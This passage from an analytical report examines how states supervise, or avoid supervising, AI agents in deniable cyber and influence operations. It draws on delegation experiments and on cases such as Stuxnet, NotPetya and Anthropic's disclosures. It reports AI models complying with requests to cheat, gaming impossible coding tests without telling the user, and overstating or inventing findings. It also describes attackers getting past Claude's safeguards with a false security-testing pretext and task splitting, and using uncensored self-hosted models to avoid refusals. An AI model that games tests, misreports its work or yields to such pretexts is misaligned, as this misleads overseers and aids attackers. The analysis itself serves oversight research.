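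A simpler safeguard is an end date set before launch, which requires no later contact. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was set to stop in 2012. An end date limits how long an agent can do damage, but it won't stop the agent early if a hospital's systems fail on the second day.

Stopping an agent also requires somebody to remember that it exists. *Who Can Say No?* describes an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on, and notes that the agent stores the instruction but not its purpose. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, so the figures are rough. The "floating" authority for the Castro plots posed a similar danger, because the CIA's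 new director had no document to revoke. If an intelligence service keeps few records of a deniable operation, its next director could inherit a running agent without knowing it.

Live contact does not guarantee that operators can stop an agent in time either. Richard and colleagues warn that the presence of an operator does not prove that anyone is in control, because agents are hard to understand and leave little time to intervene. Dotterrer and colleagues say that operators need to know why an agent acted before they can judge whether to step in. If the agent could have shut down the hospital in ten seconds, an operator in live contact might not have stopped it, so a silent operation gave up less control than it seems.

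### Adding a contractor

IAPS expects contractors to be among the earliest users of highly autonomous hacking agents. Many governments already use contractors for cyber operations, partly because they add another layer of deniability. IAPS warns that a contractor might use the same agent for state missions and for private profit. It also thinks that because contractors are numerous and have more freedom than a government service, they could build agents without adequate safeguards against loss of control.

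Its examples are APT41 and NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware. APT41 fits the warning well, if the American charges are right. NSO Group fits less well, because the main complaint against it is that governments used its spyware against journalists and activists, which doesn't show that a contractor escaped a government's control.

Hiring a contractor can also undo the advantages of software. A state can easily log and switch off an agent on its own computers. If a company runs the agent, the company controls the logs and the off switch, and the state has only the access the company gives it. The state can demand a copy of everything, but the demand and the copy are evidence of their relationship. The state is then supervising a human proxy again, with payments, meetings and people who may talk.

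### When does it pay to supervise less?

A simple model can show how these considerations fit together. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A sponsor gains by supervising loosely when

**Δa·E + c > Δm·k·H**

The left side is the sponsor's expected loss from close supervision. Δa is the increase in the chance that somebody traces the operation to the sponsor, E is the sponsor's loss if it is named, and c is the cost of the supervision itself. The right side is the expected loss to the sponsor that close supervision prevents. Δm is the fall in the chance of a serious unwanted act, H is the total harm from such an act, and k is the share of that harm that the sponsor expects to bear.

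Suppose that E is 100, H is 200, Δm is 0.2 and c is zero. Four cases then look like this:

| Case | Δa | k | Cost of close supervision | Harm saved for the sponsor | Better choice for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 12 | Loose |
| AI agent run and logged on the state's own computers | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5 | 12 | Close |
| AI agent inside a rival's network | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 12 | Loose |
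| Sponsor expects its denial to fail | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 32 | Close |

The second and third cases could involve the same model with the same instructions. They differ only in how much evidence supervision creates, and with these numbers the better choice changes when Δa passes 0.12. In the last case, supervision adds nothing to the risk of exposure because the sponsor expects exposure anyway. The sponsor also expects to bear more of the harm, but close supervision would be the better choice even if k stayed at 0.3.

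The result for the agent at home is fairly fragile. Loose supervision is better if reading the logs properly costs more than 7, or if operators can't understand the agent well enough to help. It is also better if watching cuts the chance of a serious accident by only 0.05, because watching then saves the sponsor 3 and costs 5. The agent in the rival's network is worth supervising closely if H exceeds 500. A sponsor might set H that high if it feared that the agent could disrupt systems connected to nuclear weapons, although it might then decide not to launch the agent at all.

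The model leaves out the option of not launching. It also treats the sponsor as one person, though a leader and the state as a whole may see different risks. In the second case, the state sees a low risk, but a leader who fears an inquiry at home may see a high one because the log records who approved the operation. A sponsor can also give up only part of supervision. It can give up contact with the agent and still test it, set an end date and keep records of its own decisions.

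The comparison also leaves out that accidents attract investigators. Suppose a serious unwanted act raises the chance of being traced by 0.5. Close supervision then saves the sponsor another 10, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. For the agent in the rival's network, the comparison becomes 30 against 22, so loose supervision is still better, but by much less.

Finally, the model covers one operation, but AI could let a state run many at once. According to Just Security, a shortage of skilled operators often limits cyber operations today, and agents would relax this limit. If each of 100 agents had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 87 percent. Copies of the same AI model would probably share faults, so their accidents would not be independent. This would make it more likely that no accident happens, but also that many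 agents fail in the same way at once.

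## Do people give vaguer orders when they delegate to a machine?

A sponsor can write an AI agent's instructions at home before launch, so fear of exposure abroad is little reason to keep them vague. The official who gives the order may still keep it vague to protect himself. If he tells an agent to "weaken" a ministry and it shuts down a hospital, he can say he never asked for that, much as people could dispute what the cable about Lumumba's "removal" meant. There seem to be no published experiments on officials who do this with AI, but economists and psychologists have run many experiments in which ordinary people divide small sums of money.

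### Delegating to other people

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 74 percent chose the fair split. In a second version, the stranger's payoff was hidden, but people could click a button to reveal it at no cost. In another, a computer could interrupt and make the choice, so the stranger couldn't tell who was responsible. People were significantly less generous in these versions. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the hidden-payoff result in a double-blind experiment.

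In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people either decided for themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. People tended to hire the agents who shared least, so they never had to order anyone to be selfish. A sponsor can likewise avoid ordering brutality by picking a militia known for it.

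In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested who gets the blame when a decision is delegated. They put people in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each point worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the other two 1 each. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group. If A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on B, and A almost escaped it. A was three times as likely to delegate when punishment was possible as when it was not.

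The punishing player knew that A had passed the choice on to B, so A gained this protection without hiding anything. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) found that A still escaped some of the punishment even when B could only choose between two unfair splits.

A machine may be a worse scapegoat than a person. When Bartling and Fischbacher let A delegate only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40 percent of the time, A shed some blame, but less than by delegating to a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly reports that, after a morally bad outcome, participants held a human more responsible if his teammate was an AI than if it was another human. That human was working alongside the AI, though, rather than sending it on a mission as an official would.

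*Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let people choose whether to delegate a decision about how much to give, and those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. Unlike some other experiments, this one doesn't suggest that people delegate in order to be selfish, perhaps because people who are comfortable being selfish don't need an agent.

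### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of delegation to machines. Its 13 experiments mostly used a standard test of honesty, in which participants see ten die rolls on a screen, report each one, and earn a cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

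In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | about 50% |
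| A program given a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional and found almost the same rates among those who delegated.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest with the last two methods, because these offered more plausible deniability. They reasoned that people want the money but don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the program should lie, and can claim not to have known exactly what it would do.

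This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which give them no way to claim ignorance. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Delegating seems to make some people less honest even when they have to spell out the lie.

The 15 percent figure also needs care because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14 percent of the time. But they don't seem to have turned it at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated fully. That is roughly 28 to 42 percent of everyone who used it, at least twice what chance would produce. The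 vague method probably did encourage cheating, but some of the people who chose middle settings may just have been indifferent or unsure what the dial did.

The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers, so the role of deniability can only be inferred from what people did. The deniability was also weak. The computer recorded every dial setting, and the only way to raise profit in this game was to misreport, so the setting would be good evidence against anyone who claimed to have wanted an honest report. Participants may have wanted an excuse they could believe themselves more than one that would survive an investigation.

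When delegation was optional, about half of the participants delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the method was vague. Participants did take advantage of a vague method once they were using it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, by contrast, people delegated much more often once someone could punish them. Nobody could punish the participants in the Köbis study for lying about the die, so they had less reason to delegate to avoid blame.

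### Orders in plain language

Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences, as they would a person. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human and one for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human.

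There was a small difference in a second task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an AI or a human declare their income, with a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human 85.0 percent. Independent readers saw no difference in dishonesty between the instructions for the AI and those for the human.

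This is the closest comparison to an official giving orders to an AI agent or a human proxy, and it gives little reason to expect worse orders for the machine. But it doesn't show whether people give the machine vaguer orders, because the researchers measured how much cheating people asked for, not how clearly they asked. Some instructions may have been ambiguous. In the die-roll task, independent readers thought 25 percent of the instructions asked for partial cheating, while the people who wrote them put the figure at 10 percent. The writers may have been hinting, or they may not have wanted to admit what they had asked for.

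Other research on how people behave with machines is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people acted more generously through artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. A human subordinate who receives a shameful order witnesses it and may think less of whoever gave it. An official who gives the order to a machine avoids that embarrassment, even if the machine keeps a better record.

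### Subordinates who refuse

Humans and machines differed most clearly in how they responded to dishonest orders. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the humans complied, while the AI model GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In the tax task the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied with most such requests in both tasks.

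The researchers tried to stop this by adding warnings. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4 but much less well on the newer models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban at the end of the user's message, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances," but a user who wants the model to cheat is unlikely to add it.

In covert work, a subordinate's willingness to comply probably matters more than how officials phrase their orders. A reluctant subordinate can act as an informal check on a bad order. His superior has to state the order plainly, find someone else or drop the idea, and each of these gives people another chance to think. If the subordinate is an AI agent that complies, an official can turn a bad idea into an operation without anyone objecting.

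But the headline figures overstate how much human agents restrain cheating. Köbis and colleagues report that in the tax task, 35 percent of human responses to a request for full cheating were completely honest, the same share as for the machine. The difference was in partial cheating, which made up 39 percent of the human responses and 4 percent of the machine's.

Something similar happened in the plot against Lumumba. A CIA officer told the Church Committee that Richard Bissell had asked him to go to the Congo and kill Lumumba. He refused to take part in a killing but agreed to go and try to lure Lumumba out of UN protection so that his Congolese enemies could arrest him. His refusal didn't end the plot either, since the CIA had already given the job to others.

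A sponsor can also choose subordinates who won't refuse. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. An intelligence service can recruit for loyalty and replace an officer who objects, which none of the participants writing instructions could do. A service that uses an AI agent therefore loses only the resistance it would still have met from the people it picked.

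### Newer models

The four models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiments on 2026 models. The compliance rates may well have changed. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models answer moral dilemmas more honestly when they reason before answering. It tested small models with published weights, but most leading models now reason in this way.

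The nearest evidence on current models comes from programming tasks that models can't solve honestly because the program's tests contradict its written specification. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of such tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a similar trial from September and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and pointed out the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent.

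Because nobody asked the models to cheat, these trials don't measure obedience and are more relevant to vague orders. The three models that cheated found a dishonest method on their own, and they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27 percent of those cases. An official who sets a goal and asks no questions might get the same result and never learn how the agent achieved it.

Because models differ, a sponsor can also choose how much resistance it meets. It could pick a compliant model or retrain one that it hosts itself. A model's honesty therefore mainly constrains sponsors that use the model as its developer built it.

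### From cents to covert operations

A participant who reported ten sixes gained only 25 cents, but Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. These are all petty offences that people commit for their own benefit, however. An official who orders a covert operation may believe that deceiving a rival is his duty, and so feel no guilt that a vague order could ease.

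He also has superiors, laws and possible investigators to worry about. The threat of punishment could make him vaguer than the participants were, since it made people delegate three times as often in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. It could also make him more careful, because Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether he expects anyone to read the agent's log.

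Orders in a government also pass through several people, whereas in the experiments the person who wanted the money wrote the instruction. In an intelligence service, a minister might approve a broad aim, a department head might turn it into a plan, and a technician might write the instructions for the AI agent. The minister could be vague with his staff even if the technician gave the agent precise orders. None of these experiments tested a chain like this.

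The participants also risked nothing by being vague. In the first two studies, the program could only adjust the die reports according to the dial or the examples. A real agent with a vague goal might copy the ministry's files and also shut down the hospital. An official who expects to be held responsible for the shutdown therefore has a reason to be precise that no participant had.

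## What do known cyber and influence operations show about supervision?

The participants in these experiments risked almost nothing by leaving the details to a program. Sponsors of real operations risk a great deal, yet some have launched software that they could not control afterwards. The useful questions about each known case are who supervised the operation, how closely, and whether any gaps in supervision came from the wish to deny involvement. The programs in the earliest cases followed fixed rules and could not plan as an AI agent does, but they also ran without an operator on the spot.

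### Code that ran without an operator

Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, became public in 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged building it. The fullest account of its supervision comes from David Sanger of the New York Times, who relied on unnamed officials. He reported in 2012 that President George W. Bush started the programme, and that President Obama reviewed its progress in the White House and approved further steps. If that is right, a president supervised the operation more directly than investigators could establish that any president supervised the plots against Castro.

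Nobody could watch Stuxnet directly inside the plant, however, because the control systems had no connection to the internet, so the program had to carry its instructions with it. In 2010 it turned up far outside Natanz, and by late September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. According to Sanger, officials told Obama that an error in the code had let it spread beyond the plant, and some blamed a change that the Israelis had made. Obama asked whether to shut the operation down, which would have stopped further attacks but not the copies that were already spreading, and he decided to continue.

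Deniability explains little of this loss of control. A government that planned to claim credit for Stuxnet would have had just as much trouble reaching a plant that was cut off from the internet. Stuxnet's designers had also set limits before launch. Besides the end date, they restricted the program to attacking equipment only where it found the particular arrangement of machines at Natanz, so it did little physical damage elsewhere. This limit also helped keep the operation secret, because breaking machinery all over the world would have attracted attention sooner.

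Each copy of Stuxnet also kept a record of the computers it had passed through. The designers may have wanted to know how the worm spread, but Symantec's researchers used the record to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran.

NotPetya had no comparable limits. It appeared in June 2017 in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, then spread on its own and made computers unusable. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The victims included the shipping company Maersk, a hospital system in Pennsylvania that lost access to patient records, and Russian firms such as the state oil company Rosneft. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denies responsibility.

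If the charges are right, a state service, the GRU, ran the operation itself, so the damage did not come from a proxy acting outside its control. The GRU may have lost control of the program, or it may not have cared where it spread. The damage to Russian firms suggests a mistake, but the planners could also have accepted that damage. They probably could have been more selective, because researchers at the security company ESET found that the attackers' earlier access to the accounting software let them see which organisation each copy belonged to.

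The wish for deniability clearly influenced how NotPetya looked. It demanded a ransom like a criminal program, although paying didn't get the files back. But a ransom note was enough for this disguise, and the program didn't also have to spread to any network it could reach. Deniability is therefore a poor explanation for its lack of limits. Neither sponsor could supervise its program well after release, and the difference in damage between the two programs came mostly from what the designers had decided before launch.

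### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how people supervised an AI-run intrusion. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but did not give its evidence. The group's operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

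Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. This supervision was light, but the operators were still much more involved than they would be with the silent agents that IAPS expects deniable operations to use.

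The weak point in the operators' supervision was that, at each approval point, they relied on findings Claude had written up itself. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic notes that the operators therefore had to check every claimed result.

They had their own reason to check the passwords, since one that didn't work was useless to them. They had much less reason to look for damage that the reports left out. An operator who tries a password learns whether it works, but not whether the agent crashed a server while looking for it. Checking an operation's results is therefore a poor substitute for watching how the agent gets them.

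To get past Claude's training against harmful requests, the operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they divided the operation into tasks that seemed harmless on their own. This deception also weakened their instructions, because an agent misled about whose network it is in, or why it is there, can't easily identify which side effects its real sponsor would regret.

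Unlike the officials who avoided writing things down, the operators in this campaign relied on written records. Claude automatically kept files on the systems it found, the passwords it collected and the progress of each attack. The operators used these files to resume work after interruptions and to hand it over to one another. Anthropic also saw signs that they passed their access on to other teams.

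Anthropic had its own records, and the group was exposed because it used an American company's model. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A group that cared about deniability above all else would be unlikely to send its requests to a foreign company that could read them. It may have trusted its cover story, or needed Claude's skills more than it feared exposure.

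Speed and labour explain the light supervision better than deniability does. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, far too many for a person to approve one by one. But this account comes only from Anthropic, which inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. Outsiders can't check that figure. Anthropic could see what the operators told Claude, but not what the operators' superiors had told them.

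### Intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government agencies. The Israeli company Dream discovered the attack and found that over four days the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records. In *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Kenny Huang, the chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, says it appears to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

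Taiwan's digital ministry, however, called the campaign a hybrid of manual hacking and AI agents. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* also quotes the security researcher Cris Thomas, who cautioned that "there's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose whom to attack. Both descriptions could be partly right, because Dream reconstructed the campaign from the agents' workspace, and work that people did by hand elsewhere may have left no trace there.

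The attackers later moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). A state would presumably want to be consulted before anyone targeted a nuclear agency. None of these accounts establishes whether a person or the agents made that choice, or whether a state was involved. Dream found internal messages in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, but did not name a group.

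There is better evidence of who decided what in a Russian operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. AI agents did much of the work, and some scheduled jobs kept copying victims' files without anyone involved. But a human made each decision about whom to target.

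The security company TrendAI reports in its *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) that Russian groups changed their tools as defenders caught up and chose targets that mattered to the war in Ukraine. This looks like human direction, but TrendAI did not measure how many of these decisions people made themselves. Of the state-aligned activity it describes from the first half of 2026, only one case involved an AI agent that explored and moved through a network by itself. The victim was an organisation in Thailand, and TrendAI is unsure who the attacker was.

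Another group in Anthropic's 2026 report supervised its agents less closely. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, probably lived in Changsha. They targeted about 50 organisations. Thirteen agents collected public material, including US military documents, on a schedule, and other agents searched for software flaws while the operators were away. The operators mainly developed the system, read its output and carried out the intrusions themselves. They therefore gave the agents the most freedom in tasks where a mistake was least likely to hurt anyone.

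It is unclear whether this group had a sponsor. Anthropic calls its work espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but does not identify a government client. All of the group's hands-on break-ins were against victims in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence contractor. One of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so some of the work may have been practice. If a state sponsored the group, it was relying on students to supervise the agents.

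The longest stretches of unsupervised hacking in the 2026 report involved criminals and a lone political activist, whose agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days at a time with minimal human input. These people want to avoid arrest, but they have no government involvement to hide. Low cost and convenience are therefore apparently enough to produce loose supervision, even when no state is seeking deniability.

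More supervision would not necessarily have reduced the harm to victims. Anthropic found that people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step. A supervisor protects the sponsor's interests, so supervision helps a hospital or ministry only if the sponsor would prefer not to attack it.

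North Korea's hackers are loosely organised for financial reasons. TrendAI thinks they may work in separate cells that use the same tools but must each fund their own operations, with espionage often a by-product of theft. A state short of foreign currency has an obvious reason to organise hacking this way, whether or not it wants deniability.

There is little firm evidence on whether these cells run AI models on their own machines. TrendAI reports that North Korea rents hundreds of servers around the world and uses some of them to experiment with AI. It expects the country to rely on Western and Chinese models, because sanctions and an unreliable power grid make it hard to develop strong ones at home. North Korea could run a model on its rented servers, but the North Korean uses that TrendAI names involve commercial tools such as ChatGPT. In the Taiwan case, the ministry named OpenClaw,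 open-source software for running agents, but such software can use either a self-hosted model or one on a developer's servers.

### A propaganda network that hosts its own models

The best public evidence of a state-linked operation using self-hosted models comes from CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network of fake news websites. Investigators link part of it to John Mark Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow. The threat intelligence firm Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network probably uses to write articles.

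Self-hosting removed the AI developer as an outside check on CopyCop, but the network was still supervised. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the GRU reportedly helped pay for the computers that run the models. It also directed Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that probably produced the network's deepfakes of Western politicians. By helping to fund the computers, the GRU created a payment that investigators could discover.

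The network picked uncensored versions, which suggests it was partly trying to avoid refusals. The model is small by current standards, but that matters less for writing slanted news than for breaking into a well-defended computer system. This may be why self-hosting is easier to find among propagandists than among state hackers, who still gain a lot from the strongest commercial models.

### Written orders behind fake voices

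Anthropic's 2026 report describes three state-linked influence operations whose operators carefully hid the sponsor from the audience but wrote down a lot about their own work. One operation promoted the interests of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and campaigned against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic linked it "with high confidence" to UAE government officials.

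The operator of this campaign gave Claude a standing file of instructions that set the same mission across hundreds of sessions and named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. He also ran about 300 fake social media accounts and had Claude write testimony for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, specifying that neither could mention the UAE. Here the wish to deny involvement made the order more precise, because a careless speaker could have revealed the sponsor. But the file put the named officials' deniability at serious risk, and the operator shared it with a model run by an American company.

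The users of three Iranian accounts were also careful with outsiders but careless with the model. They worked within or for named state propaganda institutions, and they used foreign phone numbers to hide their location because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Yet they repeatedly told Claude their roles and the names of their institutions. They had it write manuals, campaign plans and documents for a ministry, complete with official branding. Much of this is ordinary bureaucratic paperwork, and officials apparently saw no need to give it up to hide who was speaking.

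In the third operation, a manager used AI to supervise people. A Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran a local radio station's propaganda and passed it off as the work of local journalists. Anthropic connects him to an influence branch of Wagner that it believes the SVR took over in late 2023. He had Claude draft a three-strike dismissal procedure and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He also scored the staff's articles and asked Claude which employees to keep. A human manager might have taken days to review that many articles. If a sponsor supervises its human proxies loosely because inspectors are expensive, AI could lead it to supervise them more closely.

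Claude sometimes limited what these operators could do, but only slightly. When the coordinator asked it to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to pursue them, it refused, and he switched to anonymous sources. In a separate Russian state media operation, the model marked some claims as unverified. The user, who was supervising the output closely, used that control to make it less accurate by telling the model to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

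### Contractors who report their own success

Russia's Social Design Agency shows that a sponsor can meet its contractor often and still know little about what it is getting. The Moscow company ran a long campaign using fake copies of Western news sites. In September 2024, European journalists published the company's leaked files, and the US Justice Department released notes of meetings where Kremlin officials discussed themes and targets with the company. The officials were therefore not keeping a deniable distance from it.

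However, they depended on the agency to report how well the campaign worked. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the leaked files, concluded that the agency exaggerated its impact to win funding. It even counted Western exposés of the campaign as proof of its reach. Although the clients supervised the agency closely through frequent meetings, they had few ways to test whether a fake article had changed any German voter's mind.

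AI may make this problem worse by making text easy to produce in bulk. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little observable response from real readers. A client who judged the work by the number of articles would be badly misled about its effect. Hiring a firm did protect whoever was paying, since Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

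A platform that Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company had a more direct version of the same flaw. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics, and its dashboard showed how many views and likes they had produced. An operator could also set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million. A client could therefore learn from the dashboard only how much activity the contractor's software was generating.

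It is uncertain whether the Chinese state is in charge of the firm GoLaxy at all. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal GoLaxy documents that describe influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the firm in 2010, but that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. The Record reports that the firm described itself in the documents as a private enterprise but also claimed to serve China's national security goals.

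Vanderbilt researchers Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military. A contractor can exaggerate its client list as easily as its results. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that these customers gave the firm detailed orders or checked what it did.

### When the sponsor wants the harm

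The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines is a reason not to blame loose supervision for everything that goes wrong. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake social media accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. The Pentagon later spread similar messages to Muslim audiences in Central Asia and the Middle East. The campaign ran from 2020 to mid-2021, and the White House ordered the military to end it after Facebook executives complained.

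Supervision of the campaign was weak in some ways. Several senior American diplomats had objected to it, but a 2019 order allowed military commanders to bypass the State Department. A later Pentagon review found that the main contractor had hidden the accounts badly and that the military had too little control over its contractors, according to a person who described the review to Reuters. The military used fake accounts to hide the American role, but bypassing the diplomats seems to have had more to do with giving commanders a freer hand against China and Russia.

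But the people in charge intended the worst part of the campaign, which was spreading distrust of a vaccine. Even with perfect instructions, monitoring and records, the accounts would have posted the same messages, perhaps with better concealment. Someone outside the chain of command, such as a legislator or a health official, would have had to object, and secrecy made it harder for such people to find out. Nobody can reliably estimate how many Filipinos avoided a vaccine because of the campaign.

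### How the risks differ

A badly supervised hacking program can do its damage in minutes, in places its sponsor never considered. Propaganda usually works more slowly, and the sponsor can at least delete its own copies. In the influence cases, the more common failure is that hardly anyone reads what the sponsor paid for. Anthropic found little or no genuine engagement with most of the material it discovered. State media outlets distributed the campaigns with the widest reach.

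A sponsor can catch a false report more easily in a hacking operation than in an influence operation. The hackers in the 2025 campaign could try a password and discover that it didn't work. A hacking sponsor is therefore likely to know whether the operation succeeded, although it may not know what else the operation damaged. The Kremlin could not test the Social Design Agency's results this way, because changes in public opinion have many causes. The sponsor of an influence operation can easily see what its contractor published, but not whether it had any effect.

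Influence work can still hurt people quickly if an AI is talking to them directly. In an operation that Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, an operator tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on armed Uyghur groups. He spoke no Arabic, so he had Claude write the messages in the local dialect, translate the replies and play an expert who checked the quality of the conversation. He could approve each message, but he relied on the model that wrote it to tell him what it said and whether it was any good. A mistake could have got a person in Syria arrested or killed long before anyone noticed that the campaign had failed.

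An influence operation can also keep running after people have stopped paying attention to it. A man in Bangladesh who made fake news for supporters of an opposition party had a program that scheduled videos months in advance. Anthropic found no sign of a state behind him, but a state's contractor could do the same. The videos might go out after the political situation had changed.

### Operations that nobody has exposed

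As with human proxies, researchers can study only operations that have been exposed, and how they were exposed affects what they seem to show about supervision. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid that monitoring. Even when a developer detects an operation, it may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

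Developers also find it easiest to identify the people who write the most down. The Iranian propagandists identified themselves by naming their employers, and the UAE file listed its readers. An operator who told the model nothing about his sponsor might appear in the same report as an unidentified individual, or not at all. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent deniable operations that keep records and whose operators stay in contact with the AI. They don't rule out the silent, self-hosted agents that IAPS expects.

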